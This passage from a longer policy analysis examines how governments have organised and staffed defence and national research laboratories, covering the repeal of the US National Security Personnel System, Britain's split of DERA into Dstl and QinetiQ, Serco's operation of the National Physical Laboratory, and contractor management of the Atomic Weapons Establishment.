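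The existing laboratory projects survived because the 2003 law had kept their staff out of NSPS until October 2008. After that, the defence secretary could move them into NSPS only after deciding that it was more flexible than their existing systems. Some other research staff joined NSPS late in 2008. After its repeal, the Pentagon gave them a laboratory project with pay bands, market-based starting salaries and sabbaticals, described in *Science and Technology Reinvention Laboratory Personnel Management Demonstration Project*.

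Since the main features were so similar, the design of the bands probably doesn't explain the difference. The laboratories had more consent from their staff. No union represented the original staff at China Lake and San Diego, and when the model spread to laboratories with unions, some projects left out groups whose unions objected. The NSPS rules cut back collective bargaining, and a coalition of unions sued. Congress restored most bargaining rights in 2008, but by then the unions wanted the whole system abolished.

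NSPS also had little time to win over its staff. In OPM's experience, a project needs at least five years to win the support of two thirds of its staff, and China Lake took about seven. NSPS was repealed three and a half years after its first conversions, and because it added people throughout, many of its staff had been through only one or two rounds of raises.

The size of NSPS made it harder to be fair. In a laboratory, a senior engineer can judge a junior engineer's work, and colleagues can see whether the judgement is reasonable. NSPS had to apply one system to accountants, engineers and office staff on bases worldwide, and to train tens of thousands of supervisors to rate them. OPM had already warned that a "cookie cutter" approach could make pay flexibility less useful.

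Politics also contributed to the end of NSPS, a Bush administration project that a Democratic Congress and president repealed within a year of taking office together. The repeal is therefore weak evidence against pay bands, but good evidence that a new government can abolish a personnel system that staff haven't accepted.

### The cuts of 2025 and the limits of pay bands

The staff cuts of 2025 showed that the laboratory projects, like the rest of the civil service, are vulnerable to decisions by the president, who can freeze a federal laboratory's hiring or offer its staff money to leave. Pay bands don't prevent either. In February 2025 agencies also dismissed thousands of probationary employees, who have fewer rights of appeal than other civil servants. Several laboratories had extended probation from one year to as many as three, because research takes a long time to judge. That is sensible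 in normal times, but it leaves new scientists easier to dismiss for up to three times as long.

The projects' layoff rules probably helped little in 2025. At China Lake, managers rank staff for a layoff mainly by performance, so that the best people stay. But OPM expected most departures that year to be voluntary, and the people with the best outside offers have the most reason to accept money to leave.

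Other limits have existed since 1980. Experiments under the 1978 act cannot change federal benefits or leave. The annual general raise depends on the president and Congress, and NIST chose to follow it even when it had authority to pay more. A laboratory that depends on customers for its funding also has to charge them more to cover higher salaries.

The pay ceiling is the main constraint on hiring and keeping scarce specialists. When the Air Force Research Laboratory introduced pay bands, it kept the maximum at the top step of grade 15. A band lets a laboratory hire a young scientist for 20–30% more, but the scientist has less room for raises and may reach the ceiling sooner. After that, the laboratory can offer only bonuses or one of the few posts above grade 15. The ceiling mattered less at China Lake in the 1980s because the laboratory mainly needed to compete with industry for recent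 graduates. Bands help a laboratory much less when its candidates already earn more than the ceiling.

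## Britain divides its defence research agency: Dstl and QinetiQ

Britain moved most of its defence scientists out of the civil service, while the American defence laboratories kept theirs in it and loosened the pay rules. In 2001 the Ministry of Defence split its Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) in two. About a quarter of the staff went to a new government laboratory, Dstl, and the rest to a company, QinetiQ, which the ministry then sold in stages. The main reason for the change was that the ministry was spending much less on research, but it also wanted the company to be able to pay enough to attract people with scarce skills.

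DERA was only six years old. The ministry had created it in April 1995 from the Defence Research Agency and about twelve other science and technology offices. It did research, tested weapons and advised the ministry on what to buy. According to Physics World, it had 11,500 employees, including 9,000 research scientists, and a turnover of more than £1 billion a year.

### The managers' advice

Between 1992 and 1998 the ministry's research budget fell by more than 40% in real terms, to under £500 million, according to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007). The overall defence budget fell more slowly. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2000), Lewis Moonie, a junior defence minister, said DERA's funding had declined largely because the ministry had passed more of the risk in buying equipment to its main contractors. Bill Kincaid, who edited a journal at RUSI, a defence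 institute in London, argued in RUSI's *The Privatization of Qinetiq* that the need to privatise would have been less obvious if Britain had kept up its research spending, as the United States did when it cut its defence budget in the early 1990s.

In October 1997 DERA's managers set out five options.

| Option | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Base case | Carry on as before |
| Federated laboratories | Franchise the work to laboratories managed by leading universities, with a core of DERA staff to coordinate it |
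| Diversification | Push hard into civil markets |
| Public-private partnership | Turn the whole of DERA into a company, with outside institutions owning a growing share |
| Defence Industries Council | Give up all civil work, and any defence work that industry could do |

The managers recommended either the federated laboratories or the partnership. They noted that only the partnership would earn the Treasury much more than carrying on as before, and estimated that privatising all of DERA would raise £780 million. The federated laboratories would have resembled the contractor-run laboratories of the US Department of Energy. The government chose the partnership in July 1998 and assumed in that month's spending plans that the ministry would receive £250 million from it by April 2002.

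The managers advising the ministry could expect to gain personally if private investors came in. The auditors found that the ministry had not validated the case for a partnership. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Fourth Report*, by the MPs who follow up such audits, added that the managers had pointed out the likely proceeds but had not highlighted their own possible rewards. The ministry saw no reason why it should have validated a policy decision, but this one rested on analysis by people with a stake in the result, which is when an outside check is most useful. The ministry hired PricewaterhouseCoopers and the bank UBS Warburg only to advise on the form of the partnership, after ministers had decided to have one.

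### Dividing the agency

The ministry first wanted to privatise nearly all of DERA, with some limits on whom the company could work for. The US Defense Department objected because DERA's scientists received American information that was meant only for governments. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard, five senior officials wrote to London with concerns about the protection of secret and commercially sensitive information, conflicts between the company's commercial interests and its government work, and the future of scientific exchanges between the two countries.

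The ministry dropped this plan in May 1999. It also considered turning nearly all of DERA into a corporation with the government as majority owner. Moonie rejected this because sensitive programmes and work with foreign laboratories would not be safe enough in a corporation that had obligations to outside shareholders and whose staff were no longer civil servants. In July 2000 ministers settled on a division they called "Core Competence".

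The ministry's rule was to keep any work it could not easily transfer to the private sector. Under the plan recorded in Hansard, just under 3,000 staff would stay. They included the chemical and biological defence scientists at Porton Down in Wiltshire, most of the Centre for Defence Analysis and the Defence Radiological Protection Service. The ministry also kept teams on other sensitive projects, the computer models it used in deciding policy and purchases, and the people who managed research with allied governments. The retained staff were to give impartial advice on all areas of defence science.

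In late 2000, experts from DERA and the ministry worked out which divisions, teams and individuals each successor organisation needed. They had more than 12,000 people to allocate and, according to Hansard (2002), aimed to give both organisations a balanced set of skills that could sustain them. Each got its own computer and filing systems, and separate buildings where the two shared a site. After a three-month trial, DERA ceased to exist on 1 July 2001.

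The split also covered 148,000 records of intellectual property. QinetiQ could take what its own divisions had produced, but it could keep material from other defence companies only if current work for the ministry required it. Those companies had often given DERA technical information freely because they thought of it as part of the ministry, and now its successor would compete with them. The ministry did more than the law required, but the descriptions in the lists it sent the companies were often too vague for them to check.

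About three quarters of the staff went to QinetiQ because ministers started by asking which work had to stay in government, and privatised everything else. Ministers also believed DERA's knowledge could earn money in civil markets, and that civil companies now led in many technologies the armed forces needed. The weapons-testing ranges went to QinetiQ without a competition. The ranges were critical to buying equipment, but they needed expensive upgrades and the ministry wanted private capital.

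Sir Michael Spicer, a Conservative MP whose constituency included a DERA site, told the Commons that the government's proposal amounted to cutting the country's capability to evaluate and develop defence technology by about 75%. The Commons Defence Committee thought the risks far outweighed the benefits and said the plans rested on a "wing and a prayer", according to Public Finance's *MPs slam revised plans for defence research sell-off* (2000). Spicer's figure assumes that the ministry would lose the use of everyone who left, whereas it expected QinetiQ to remain its largest source of scientific advice. But the ministry would now have to buy that advice from a company with other customers.

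### Safeguards for advice and testing

The ministry kept a "special share" in QinetiQ, which gave it a veto over any deal that would let someone influence the company against British defence interests. It also barred defence manufacturers from bidding for a stake, because they would have owned the firm that advised the ministry on their products.

The special share also let the ministry enforce the Compliance Regime, a set of rules to keep QinetiQ's advice impartial. QinetiQ might, for example, advise the ministry on which radar to buy while helping a company that wanted to supply one. QinetiQ had to report every potential conflict of this kind and propose a "firewall", usually separate teams with separate computer and filing systems, which the ministry had to approve. If a firewall could not solve the problem and only QinetiQ could give the advice, the ministry could make QinetiQ withdraw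 from the bid.

QinetiQ reported more than 310 potential conflicts of interest between June 2001 and June 2006. The ministry required a firewall in 43% of cases and saw no conflict in 36%. In the other 21%, QinetiQ decided not to pursue the commercial work. The auditors concluded that the regime for managing them appeared to be working as intended, but the figures cover only the conflicts that QinetiQ reported. The auditors also noted that nobody outside the company independently checked whether the firewalls held. A committee of QinetiQ's own board did the checking, and a ministry official attended as an observer. The ministry thought that its frequent dealings with QinetiQ, its legal rights and the threat to the company's reputation were enough, but in September 2006 it decided to have its internal auditors examine the regime. It also planned, in April 2008, to lift its ban on QinetiQ manufacturing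 defence equipment, which was likely to create more conflicts.

In February 2003 the ministry signed the Long Term Partnering Agreement with QinetiQ, a 25-year contract covering the test ranges and worth up to £5.6 billion. DERA had charged each customer a share of the ranges' fixed costs, which made tests so expensive that customers avoided them, and the ranges received too little investment. Under the new contract the ministry paid the fixed costs centrally, and customers paid only the direct cost of each test. The contract assumed that QinetiQ would spend £136 million on upgrades and reorganisation in the first five years. The ministry later extended the contract.

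The ministry and QinetiQ renegotiate the price every five years, and from the tenth year QinetiQ can end the contract if it doesn't accept the result. Since no other company could provide the service, the ministry needed its own estimate of what the work should cost. It decided to start building one in February 2007, four years after signing and about a year before the first price review.

### The price

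The ministry sold QinetiQ in two main steps. In February 2003 it sold 33.8% to the Carlyle Group, an American private equity firm, and 3.7% to staff. In February 2006 it floated the company on the London Stock Exchange. By October 2007 the ministry had received £576 million after costs and still held shares worth £235 million. DERA and its successors had spent another £68 million, mostly on the restructuring. The auditors praised the flotation but criticised the sale to Carlyle, and the Public Accounts Committee cited their estimate that taxpayers could have received £90 million more, about 11% of the £811 million in cash and shares.

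The competition that Carlyle won was weak. It opened in March 2002, when the market for technology shares was poor and QinetiQ had existed for only eight months. QinetiQ's chairman, Sir John Egan, wanted to improve the business first, but the Treasury had agreed to credit the ministry with the £250 million only if the sale was complete before 31 March 2003. The ministry rejected Serco, the only bidder that wasn't a private equity firm, early on. Just two firms made final bids that met the ministry's terms, and it found only Carlyle's acceptable. It then chose Carlyle before settling the test-range contract or the deficit in QinetiQ's pension fund. With no rival bidding against it, Carlyle negotiated its valuation of the business down from £374 million to £319 million. Consultants working for the auditors later put the value at £341–513 million. The ministry replied that only a buyer's price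 shows what a business is worth, and that delay might have driven Carlyle away.

QinetiQ's managers did much better than the ministry.

| Investor | Invested by early 2003 | Value at the 2006 flotation | Value per £1 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten top managers | £0.54 million | £107 million | £200 |
| Wider group of senior managers | £0.45 million | £65 million | £145 |
| Other staff who bought shares | £4.6 million | £41 million | £9 |
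| Ministry of Defence | £78 million | £690 million | £9 |
| Carlyle | £42 million | £374 million | £9 |

The managers held riskier shares than the other investors, and would have lost their money if the company had grown too little. They would receive extra shares if the investment of Carlyle and the ministry more than tripled in value, and the top ten managers would receive still more if it more than quadrupled. Before approving the scheme, the ministry modelled growth of up to five times. At five times, the chief executive, Sir John Chisholm, would have made £10 million. The company's shares rose more than tenfold, and his stake was worth £26 million.

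Chisholm told the auditors he had raised concerns beforehand about managers making large returns from a private equity investor. The auditors thought smaller rewards could have produced the same growth. The ministry and QinetiQ disagreed, arguing that a different scheme could have held back the company's growth and reduced what taxpayers earned.

### What happened to the state's expertise

A higher price for QinetiQ would not have kept more scientists in the ministry. Kincaid thought the money mattered little because the sums were tiny beside the defence budget. He worried more that a company might be unable to give independent advice, that Britain had lost many outstanding research facilities because they didn't make money, and that research was underfunded.

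The sale doesn't explain all of those losses. In June 2000, a year before the division, the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, defended the closure of DERA's aero-engine test facilities at Pyestock in Hampshire, saying there would be too little work for them after 2002, according to Hansard. DERA's budget was shrinking, and it would probably have closed other facilities even if the state had kept the whole agency.

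The strongest argument for privatisation is that it protected a business important to national defence, as the Public Accounts Committee accepted. QinetiQ's revenue grew by 48% between 2003 and 2007 while the ministry's research budget continued to fall. But nearly all of the growth came from buying American companies, and British revenue rose only 3% from 2003 to 2006. QinetiQ did keep its British business roughly steady, which DERA might not have managed, but growth in its American business does not help the ministry assess equipment such as radar.

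There is little evidence of how the division affected staff. As the ministry had intended, QinetiQ linked pay to the market and to individual performance, and its resignation rate was consistently lower than that of comparable employers. But the auditors could not tell whether the company had become better at filling hard-to-fill posts. When an MP asked in 2002 what expertise the division might have cost, Moonie replied that both organisations were attracting and keeping good people, but gave no figures. The resignation rate also doesn't measure the skills that scientists may lose when they change to a different kind of work.

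The ministry now had to buy much of the advice and nearly all of the testing that its own staff had previously provided. In 2006 it still accounted for about 57% of QinetiQ's revenue, mostly through contracts awarded without competition. The ministry planned to open more of its research to other bidders, partly to depend less on QinetiQ, but in 2007 it did not monitor how much of the relevant research budget went to the company.

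Buying research well also takes skill, commercial as well as scientific. The National Audit Office's *The Management of Defence Research and Technology*, written after the division, said that the ministry had more to do in setting priorities and planning its programme. The auditors also thought that the ministry had not fully understood the commercial value of the test-range contract when it accepted a £30 million reduction in Carlyle's offer because of it. The calculation left out the fees for individual tests, which the sale documents had forecast at £50–60 million a year. The ministry and its bankers rejected this criticism. Any gap was in commercial knowledge more than in science, and keeping more physicists would not have filled it.

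The Americans accepted the final plan more readily than the first. Hoon told Parliament that allied governments generally supported it, as long as Britain protected information meant only for governments. Spicer quoted a scientist at a US naval laboratory who expected "a big loss in exchange of information" until the two halves of DERA had shown that they were separate. Both accounts may be right, because officials can approve an exchange that individual scientists then use less. The formal collaboration survived, and Dstl still cites work with international partners as one reason it employs its own experts.

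The sale also did not settle the argument over research spending. In 2007 MPs pressed the ministry to spend more, but its chief scientific adviser, Sir Roy Anderson, thought it did not need to "at the moment", according to The Register (2007).

### Dstl in 2026

Until April 2017, Dstl was a trading fund, a government body that covers its costs by charging customers. It then became an ordinary executive agency within the defence budget. It employs around 4,800 people, most of them at Porton Down and at Portsdown Hill in Hampshire, according to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, which marks its 25th anniversary. That is at least 60% more than ministers in 2000 planned to keep. This suggests they underestimated how much had to stay in government, although Dstl also works for other customers, including the Home Office.

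The total may now be falling, since Dstl put it at more than 5,000 a year earlier. The ministry had restricted recruitment, so Dstl was hiring only for priority posts. Dstl's staff are civil servants, so it must also keep to the annual limit on pay awards. QinetiQ competes for the same engineers and is not bound by that limit.

Dstl lists the loss of critical scientific capabilities among its main corporate risks. To guard against it, managers assess the health of each capability and plan recruitment around the results, and outside reviewers check the assessments. This is more systematic than anything the ministry described in 2000, when it asked mainly which work was too sensitive to sell. But after identifying a weak team, Dstl still needs permission and money to hire people for it.

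Dstl also spends heavily on research by universities and companies. Its programme passed £1 billion for the first time in 2023–24. Proposals now come through a "single front door". Staff there look for one piece of research that can answer several requests, and turn away requests that don't fit defence priorities. To do this well, they must know enough science to see when two military customers are asking for the same research.

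The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 may change this role. It proposed a Defence Research and Evaluation organisation, which techUK, a trade association for technology companies, describes as an evolution of Dstl and the ministry's other science teams (*defence tech and the strategic defence review*). The new body would focus on supporting early-stage research outside government and would give universities a way into defence work, according to a passage quoted in EX2's *Defence has awarded $6.2 million to three Australian-based companies*. It might keep the Dstl name. In September 2025 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said the government had not yet decided what form it would take (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). A separate body, UK Defence Innovation, opened in July 2025 with a protected budget of £400 million a year to find and use new technology for the armed forces (UK Parliament,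 *Defence Reform*, 2025).

If the new organisation mainly funds other people's research, its scientists will do less of their own and could gradually lose the ability to judge what they are funding. In biological defence, at least, the government is still investing in its own laboratories. It has committed £580 million to a new laboratory and other modernisation at Porton Down, according to *Project Andromeda* (Cazalet, 2026).

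## Contractor operation of Britain's National Physical Laboratory

In 1995, six years before it broke up DERA, the British government made a less drastic change at the civilian National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Teddington, south-west London, keeping ownership but hiring a company to run it. NPL dates from 1900 and keeps Britain's standards of time, length, mass and other physical quantities. A manufacturer can trust its gauges because a chain of comparisons links them to NPL's instruments. NPL also researches better ways to measure. In 2025 one of its new atomic clocks began helping to steer International Atomic Time, according to NPL's *NPL Management Limited annual report and financial statements 2025* (2026), and twenty NHS hospitals have completed its checks on a precise form of radiotherapy.

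### Why ministers hired Serco

In the early 1990s NPL was an executive agency of the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), which was also its main customer. Michael Heseltine, the minister in charge, announced his plans for the department's laboratories in April 1994. He said agency status had made them more efficient, but they couldn't raise capital or look for new markets as freely as private firms (Hansard, 1994). Their workloads were also falling. NPL had to shrink to fit a smaller measurement budget, and Heseltine thought a private manager would do this more effectively.

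He planned to sell the department's engineering laboratory and turn its chemistry laboratory into an independent non-profit company. The review ruled out selling NPL because buyers showed little interest and a standards laboratory has to look independent, according to the National Audit Office's *The Termination of the PFI Contract for the National Physical Laboratory* (2006). A hundred MPs signed a parliamentary motion, *Threat To Government Research Laboratories* (1994), which asked the government to stop before it caused "the destruction of the Scientific Civil Service".

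Five groups bid, and the department chose Serco, a company that runs public services under contract. Ministers said Serco's bid offered better value than its closest rival or leaving NPL as an agency, according to Hansard (1995). On 1 October 1995 nearly all the staff moved to NPL Management Limited, which Serco owned. The contract ran for five years and required NPL to remain one of the world's great measurement laboratories. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering agreed to advise the minister on whether NPL was keeping its long-term capability.

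DTI bought a broadly defined programme of research at rates agreed in advance and paid no management fee, according to Hansard (1996). At the American national laboratories, by contrast, the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. DTI also paid £1.55 million at the start for one-off costs, which Hansard records as cheaper than including them in the rates. The department kept the buildings and charged Serco £1.6 million a year in rent. Serco presumably made its profit by doing the work for less than the agreed rates and by finding other customers. This gives a contractor good reason to remove waste, but it also encourages neglect of skills that won't earn money until after the contract ends, so the advice from the two academies was a sensible precaution.

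### NPL under Serco

For *Management of scientific institutions NPL 1995–98*, Whelan (2000) interviewed staff at the end of 1998 and examined how industry and partner research groups saw the laboratory. The contract had cut the cost of research programmes significantly, mostly through better planning and management. Less restrictive recruitment had brought in younger scientists with new ideas. Whelan found no damage to the quality of the science or to NPL's international standing, and no serious loss of motivation. However, the laboratory's culture had changed little, and it was still not responsive enough to customers, something ministers had hoped a private manager would improve.

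Wallard (2001, *Successful contractorisation*) reported that NPL employed about 150 more scientists, an increase of about 20%, as a result of the new management's savings and restructuring. This account came from inside the laboratory, so it deserves some caution, but it fits Whelan's findings on recruitment. Neither study can separate the effect of the contractor from that of leaving the civil service, because the two changes happened on the same day.

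In December 2003 the government chose Serco to run NPL for ten more years from April 2004, in a contract worth about £500 million, according to Serco's *Re Contract* (2003). In *National Physical Laboratory* (2008), Pethica, NPL's chief scientific adviser, described the laboratory as functioning "as a private institution", although the government still provided much of its funding and direction.

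### The building contract

Serco was also involved in a separate contract for new buildings, which went badly. By the early 1990s NPL's old buildings had deteriorated enough to threaten the quality of its work. In July 1998 the department signed a 25-year Private Finance Initiative (PFI) contract with Laser, a company that Serco and the construction group John Laing owned equally. Under PFI, private firms pay for a public building and the government pays them a yearly charge to use it. Laser was to build 16 linked modules with more than 400 laboratories for about £96 million, and the department would pay £11.5 million a year once they were ready.

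The department had considered giving one consortium both the buildings and the science. It decided against this because nobody could specify NPL's scientific needs 25 years ahead, and because it could not promise a fixed amount of work for so long. Because the two contracts were separate, the failure of the building contract did not end the operating contract.

Some of the new laboratories had to stay within 0.1°C of a set temperature. Laing's construction company tested a mock-up of one, and between 17% and 98% of the measurement points passed, depending on the design and the equipment in the room. It reached 98% only by turning off every source of heat, including the lights. Eight laboratories had strict limits on noise too low to hear, and none met them. Seven of the eight also needed precise temperature control, and Laser concluded that the air-conditioning this required made the noise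 limits impossible to meet.

The 13 main phases of construction were between 6.5 and 46 months late, with an average delay of two years. Laser had paid the builder, Laing, for progress whether or not the rooms met the specification. By autumn 2001 Laing had received £76 million of its fixed price of £82 million, but only nine modules were finished and the rest would cost at least another £45 million. Laing was in financial trouble and threatened to abandon the project, so Laser released it from responsibility for making the design work. Laser then ran short of money itself. In December 2004 the department paid £75 million to end the contract and take over the buildings.

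The department had doubted the design before it signed. It had offered to take the designers to NIST, NPL's American counterpart, where another firm had designed systems for stricter temperature control, but they did not go. The department did not insist on changes because it wanted responsibility for the design to stay clearly with the private sector. After the problems appeared, it hired the firm that had worked at NIST, but told it not to say anything the contractors could later use to shift the blame. So the state was an intelligent customer in that it could recognise a bad design, but the contract gave it good reasons not to correct one.

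The threat of ending the contract was also weaker than it looked. The department considered ending it at least three times from 2001, but its lawyers warned that it might have to pay damages, and it doubted that anyone else would take on the job.

| Who | What they put in | What they lost |
|---|---|---|
| John Laing | Not available | £67 million |
| Laing's subcontractors | Not available | At least £12 million |
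| Lenders | £85 million | £18 million |
| Laser's owners, Serco and Laing | £4 million | All of it |
| The department | £122 million | It received unfinished buildings worth £85 million |

The National Audit Office concluded that private firms had borne most of the loss, at least £100 million in all. It thought the department had not received full value for money in the short to medium term, but had limited its losses. The department expected to spend another £18 million to finish the work by March 2007. This time it took on the construction risk itself, because its team by then knew the buildings well.

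The auditors also found that the science had not suffered. The new buildings were on a part of the site with little scientific activity, so researchers could stay in the old ones. The auditors checked the effect on research by following four projects there, interviewing and shadowing one scientist on each over four weeks. Conditions in the old laboratories were sometimes poor, and scientists waited years for improvements, but having these laboratories meant that the department never had to accept faulty new buildings in a hurry.

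### The return to state ownership

In 2011 a former partner at the accountancy firm KPMG compared private, contractor-run and state-run British laboratories, including NPL, and concluded that the government should consider privatising more of them or contracting out their operation (Research Professional News, *Time to consider privatising research labs, argues report*, 2011). In 2012 the government instead moved NPL away from private operation.

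In *Future operation of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL)*, the science minister, Willetts (2012), told Parliament he would not extend Serco's contract beyond March 2014. He did not criticise the company, and he called NPL one of the world's top three national measurement institutes. He wanted universities to help strengthen its basic research, use its spare space and set up a postgraduate institute. He thought they should have "a clear, long-term stake" in owning and operating NPL, which was impossible under a contract that had to be time-limited.

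Willetts's argument is more convincing against short contracts with uncertain renewal than against contractor operation in general. American agreements are time-limited too, yet Argonne's operator has kept its contract since 2006, and Serco itself had run NPL for 17 years when Willetts made his statement. But Serco had to win the work again in a competition, and a contractor that may lose a laboratory in a few years has little reason to pay for facilities that its successor will use.

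Four universities led bids, according to the government's *Future operation of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL)*. In July 2014 Willetts chose Strathclyde and Surrey and announced that his department would own NPL Management Limited (Willetts 2014). Serco stayed until the end of the year under a short extension, and the state took over NPL Management Limited on 1 January 2015. In the final agreement, signed in March, the two universities promised £10 million over five years for joint research centres, regional hubs and the postgraduate institute, according to the University of Surrey's *Launch of new partnership arrangement for future operation* (2015). That was £2 million a year, compared with roughly £50 million a year for Serco's contract.

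The universities' stake was therefore smaller than Willetts had first suggested. The state owns all of the company, and each university has one of the twelve seats on its board. The partnership has lasted, though, and the postgraduate institute has produced more than 300 PhDs.

The staff kept the same employer throughout, so they did not rejoin the civil service when the contract ended. Contracting out had removed them from it, as the MPs who signed the 1994 motion said it would, and this may have been the contract's most lasting effect. A state-owned company now employs NPL's staff. The department could probably have set up such a company in 1995 without Serco if all it wanted was more freedom over hiring.

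### The National Nuclear Laboratory

The National Nuclear Laboratory, which works on nuclear fission for government and industry, had a contractor for a much shorter time. A consortium of Serco, Battelle and the University of Manchester managed it from 2009. The government extended the contract twice, then let it lapse by mutual agreement at the end of September 2013. It thanked the consortium for turning the laboratory into "a viable commercial entity" (*Management contract to run the National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL)*, 2013). The consortium's two secondees stayed on as managing director and finance director.

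The laboratory is now a state-owned limited company, and UK Government Investments, which helps ministries oversee such companies, expects it to follow public-sector rules on money and risk. A later government review, the *Strategic review of the National Nuclear Laboratory*, recommended "a more directive role" for ministers, partly so that the government could remain an intelligent customer of nuclear technology. Contractors seem to have made both laboratories more businesslike. Ministers took back control when they wanted something that customers were less likely to pay for, such as long-term research at NPL. The Atomic Weapons Establishment kept its contractor for longer.

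### Before and after

It is hard to say whether NPL has done better under Serco or under the state, because the available figures count different things.

| Year | Operator | Staff | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Serco | 700 | £42 million |
| 2014 | Serco | More than 500 scientists and engineers | About £50 million a year from the main contract |
| 2025 | State-owned company | 1,451, of whom 1,042 were technical staff | £200.8 million |

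The 1997 figures come from Times Higher Education and the 2014 staff figure from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. They conflict with Wallard's, which imply about 900 scientists around 2000. NPL may have shrunk after that, or the sources may define a scientist differently. All the figures date from 1995 or later, so they can't show what Serco changed.

Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so NPL's income per employee has risen by only about 15% in real terms. NPL also now pays the government about £19.9 million a year for its premises, twelve times its 1995 rent, so some of its public funding goes back to its owner. In 2025 income grew by 11.6%, mainly because of two government programmes, for a national timing network and for testing telecoms equipment. This growth may have depended more on what the government wanted to buy than on who owned the company.

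There is no comparable data series for scientific output. Whelan's interviews, the assessors Wallard cites and Willetts's praise all suggest that quality held up under Serco, and the atomic clock suggests that it has held up since. However, none of this evidence measures a difference between the two periods.

As an agency, NPL had to follow civil-service hiring rules, and Serco later relaxed recruitment. Now a state-owned company, NPL has kept some freedom because its own board committee sets pay, but the committee includes a ministry representative and sets pay "with wider public sector pay policy in mind". The median employee earned £52,590 in 2025. Average bonuses, excluding the highest-paid director's, fell from £1,603 to £514. NPL also closed its final-salary pension scheme to further accrual in June 2024, which, as at Los Alamos, removes a reason for experienced staff to stay. Only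 6.3% of people on its graduate scheme have left, but its annual report gives no turnover rate for experienced scientists, and NPL lists the inability to attract and retain talent among its most significant risks.

### NPL in 2026

NPL is a public corporation, a state-owned body that trades as a company, according to its *Corporate information*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology owns NPL and also houses the AI Security Institute. In October 2025 NPL hosted a meeting of scientists and officials on how measurement science could improve the testing of AI.

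The government's measurement programme provided £95.1 million of NPL's income in 2025, a little under half. According to Find a Tender, the government's contracts website, the ministry tested whether other suppliers wanted to take over any of nine parts of the programme, then decided to keep a single contract with NPL for several years from April 2026. According to an earlier notice on the site, no other provider could compete because the work needs so much specialised equipment and expertise. Competition was part of the case for contracting out in 1994, but the government's only plausible supplier for this work is now a laboratory it owns.

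The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Framework Document* (2025), its agreement with NPL, provides for reviews of NPL's status. The laboratory's annual report, published in July 2026, mentions no such review, and NPL's directors expected no major changes in the coming year. They had planned an outside review of the board for early 2026, and the pay committee was still rewriting its principles.

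## Contractor operation of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire. Contractors ran it from 1993 until 2021, when the Ministry of Defence took it over. AWE was the British laboratory most like the American weapons laboratories, in both its work and its use of a contractor.

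The Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991 allowed a company to do the establishment's work on the defence secretary's behalf, and the government set up AWE plc to do this in 1992. Hunting-BRAE, a private consortium, began running the company in 1993. In 1999 the Ministry of Defence held a competition and gave a 25-year contract to AWE Management Limited, according to Wallace (2020), the defence secretary who later ended the contract.

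### Who owned, ran and paid for what

AWE Management Limited was a consortium. By 2020 the American arms company Lockheed Martin held 51% of it, and Serco and the engineering firm Jacobs held 24.5% each, according to RUSI's *No Go for GOCO*. The consortium owned AWE plc, which ran the sites, employed the staff and held the nuclear licences. The ministry owned the sites, decided what warheads it needed and paid for everything.

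The ministry had the most reason to keep costs down, but it was badly placed to do so. AWE plc had to satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that a design was safe before it could build on a licensed site, and neither body had a legal duty to seek value for money. If AWE plc specified a thicker wall than the rules required, this pleased the regulator, and the ministry paid for the extra concrete. The Public Accounts Committee's *Defence Nuclear Infrastructure* (2020) records that all parties accepted there had been some "gold-plating" at the nuclear sites. At civil nuclear sites, the operator pays for a new building first and the government reimburses it, which makes it easier to reward savings.

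The consortium earned fees and lost nothing when building costs rose. Its suppliers were mostly paid their costs plus a margin, so the ministry also covered their overruns. AWE earned extra fees when the ministry postponed work, which the ministry did partly to save money within a financial year. On the Mensa project, postponements contributed to a £97 million cost increase that included extra fees for AWE.

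In 2016 the ministry renegotiated the contract, bringing AWE under rules that give the ministry a clearer view of costs when a supplier faces no competition. AWE also renegotiated contracts with its own suppliers, and 85% of those contracts then had a fixed or target price, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020).

### Why the ministry took AWE back

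Three building projects at AWE had gone badly. Mensa was a new plant at Burghfield for assembling and dismantling warheads, Pegasus was for making enriched uranium components, and Hydrus was for experiments that use X-rays to study how a warhead's materials behave under explosive force. Mensa's forecast cost rose from £734 million in 2011 to £1.8 billion in 2019, when it was 6.3 years late. The ministry expected to spend another £21 million keeping the old plant fit for use in the meantime. It paused Pegasus until the design was mature and the needs of the next warhead were clear.

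AWE plc also had safety problems. ONR had kept Aldermaston under enhanced attention since 2013 because of its ageing buildings and delays in replacing them. A court fined AWE plc £1 million in 2018 over an electrical incident in 2017, and in 2020 ONR announced a second prosecution over another in 2019.

In January 2020 the auditors reported that even the renegotiated contract was "not well suited" to long and complex building projects, as quoted by RUSI. In May the Public Accounts Committee told the ministry to stop writing contracts in which the transfer of risk to companies was "illusory". The ministry conceded that nuclear programmes are too risky for private companies to carry, so the state pays for failure whoever owns the site. This seems the strongest argument against the contract, since a private owner's fee is justified partly by the risk it takes on.

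These reports probably did not prompt the change. The ministry had used a clause in the contract to begin considering other arrangements in July 2019, six months before the audit appeared. In November 2020 Wallace announced that AWE would return to state ownership, about four years before the contract was due to end. He blamed nobody and credited the existing arrangement with bringing stability.

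### The ministry's share of the blame

The auditors had examined three projects at nuclear sites, and only Mensa was at AWE. The other two were at sites that companies both owned and ran.

| Project | Site owner | Site operator | Original forecast | Forecast in 2019 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mensa, Burghfield | Ministry of Defence | AWE | £734 million | £1,806 million | 6.3 years |
| Submarine building hall, Barrow | BAE Systems | BAE Systems | £111 million | £240 million | 1.7 years |
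| Reactor core plant, Derby | Rolls-Royce | Rolls-Royce | £328 million | £474 million, without the second building's construction | 5.1 years |

Mensa did worst, but all three projects overran, and the ministry was the customer for each. The National Audit Office attributed 48% of the combined cost increase to the ministry starting construction before it had settled the requirements or the design. A different owner would not have prevented that mistake, which accounted for nearly £400 million of Mensa's £1.07 billion increase.

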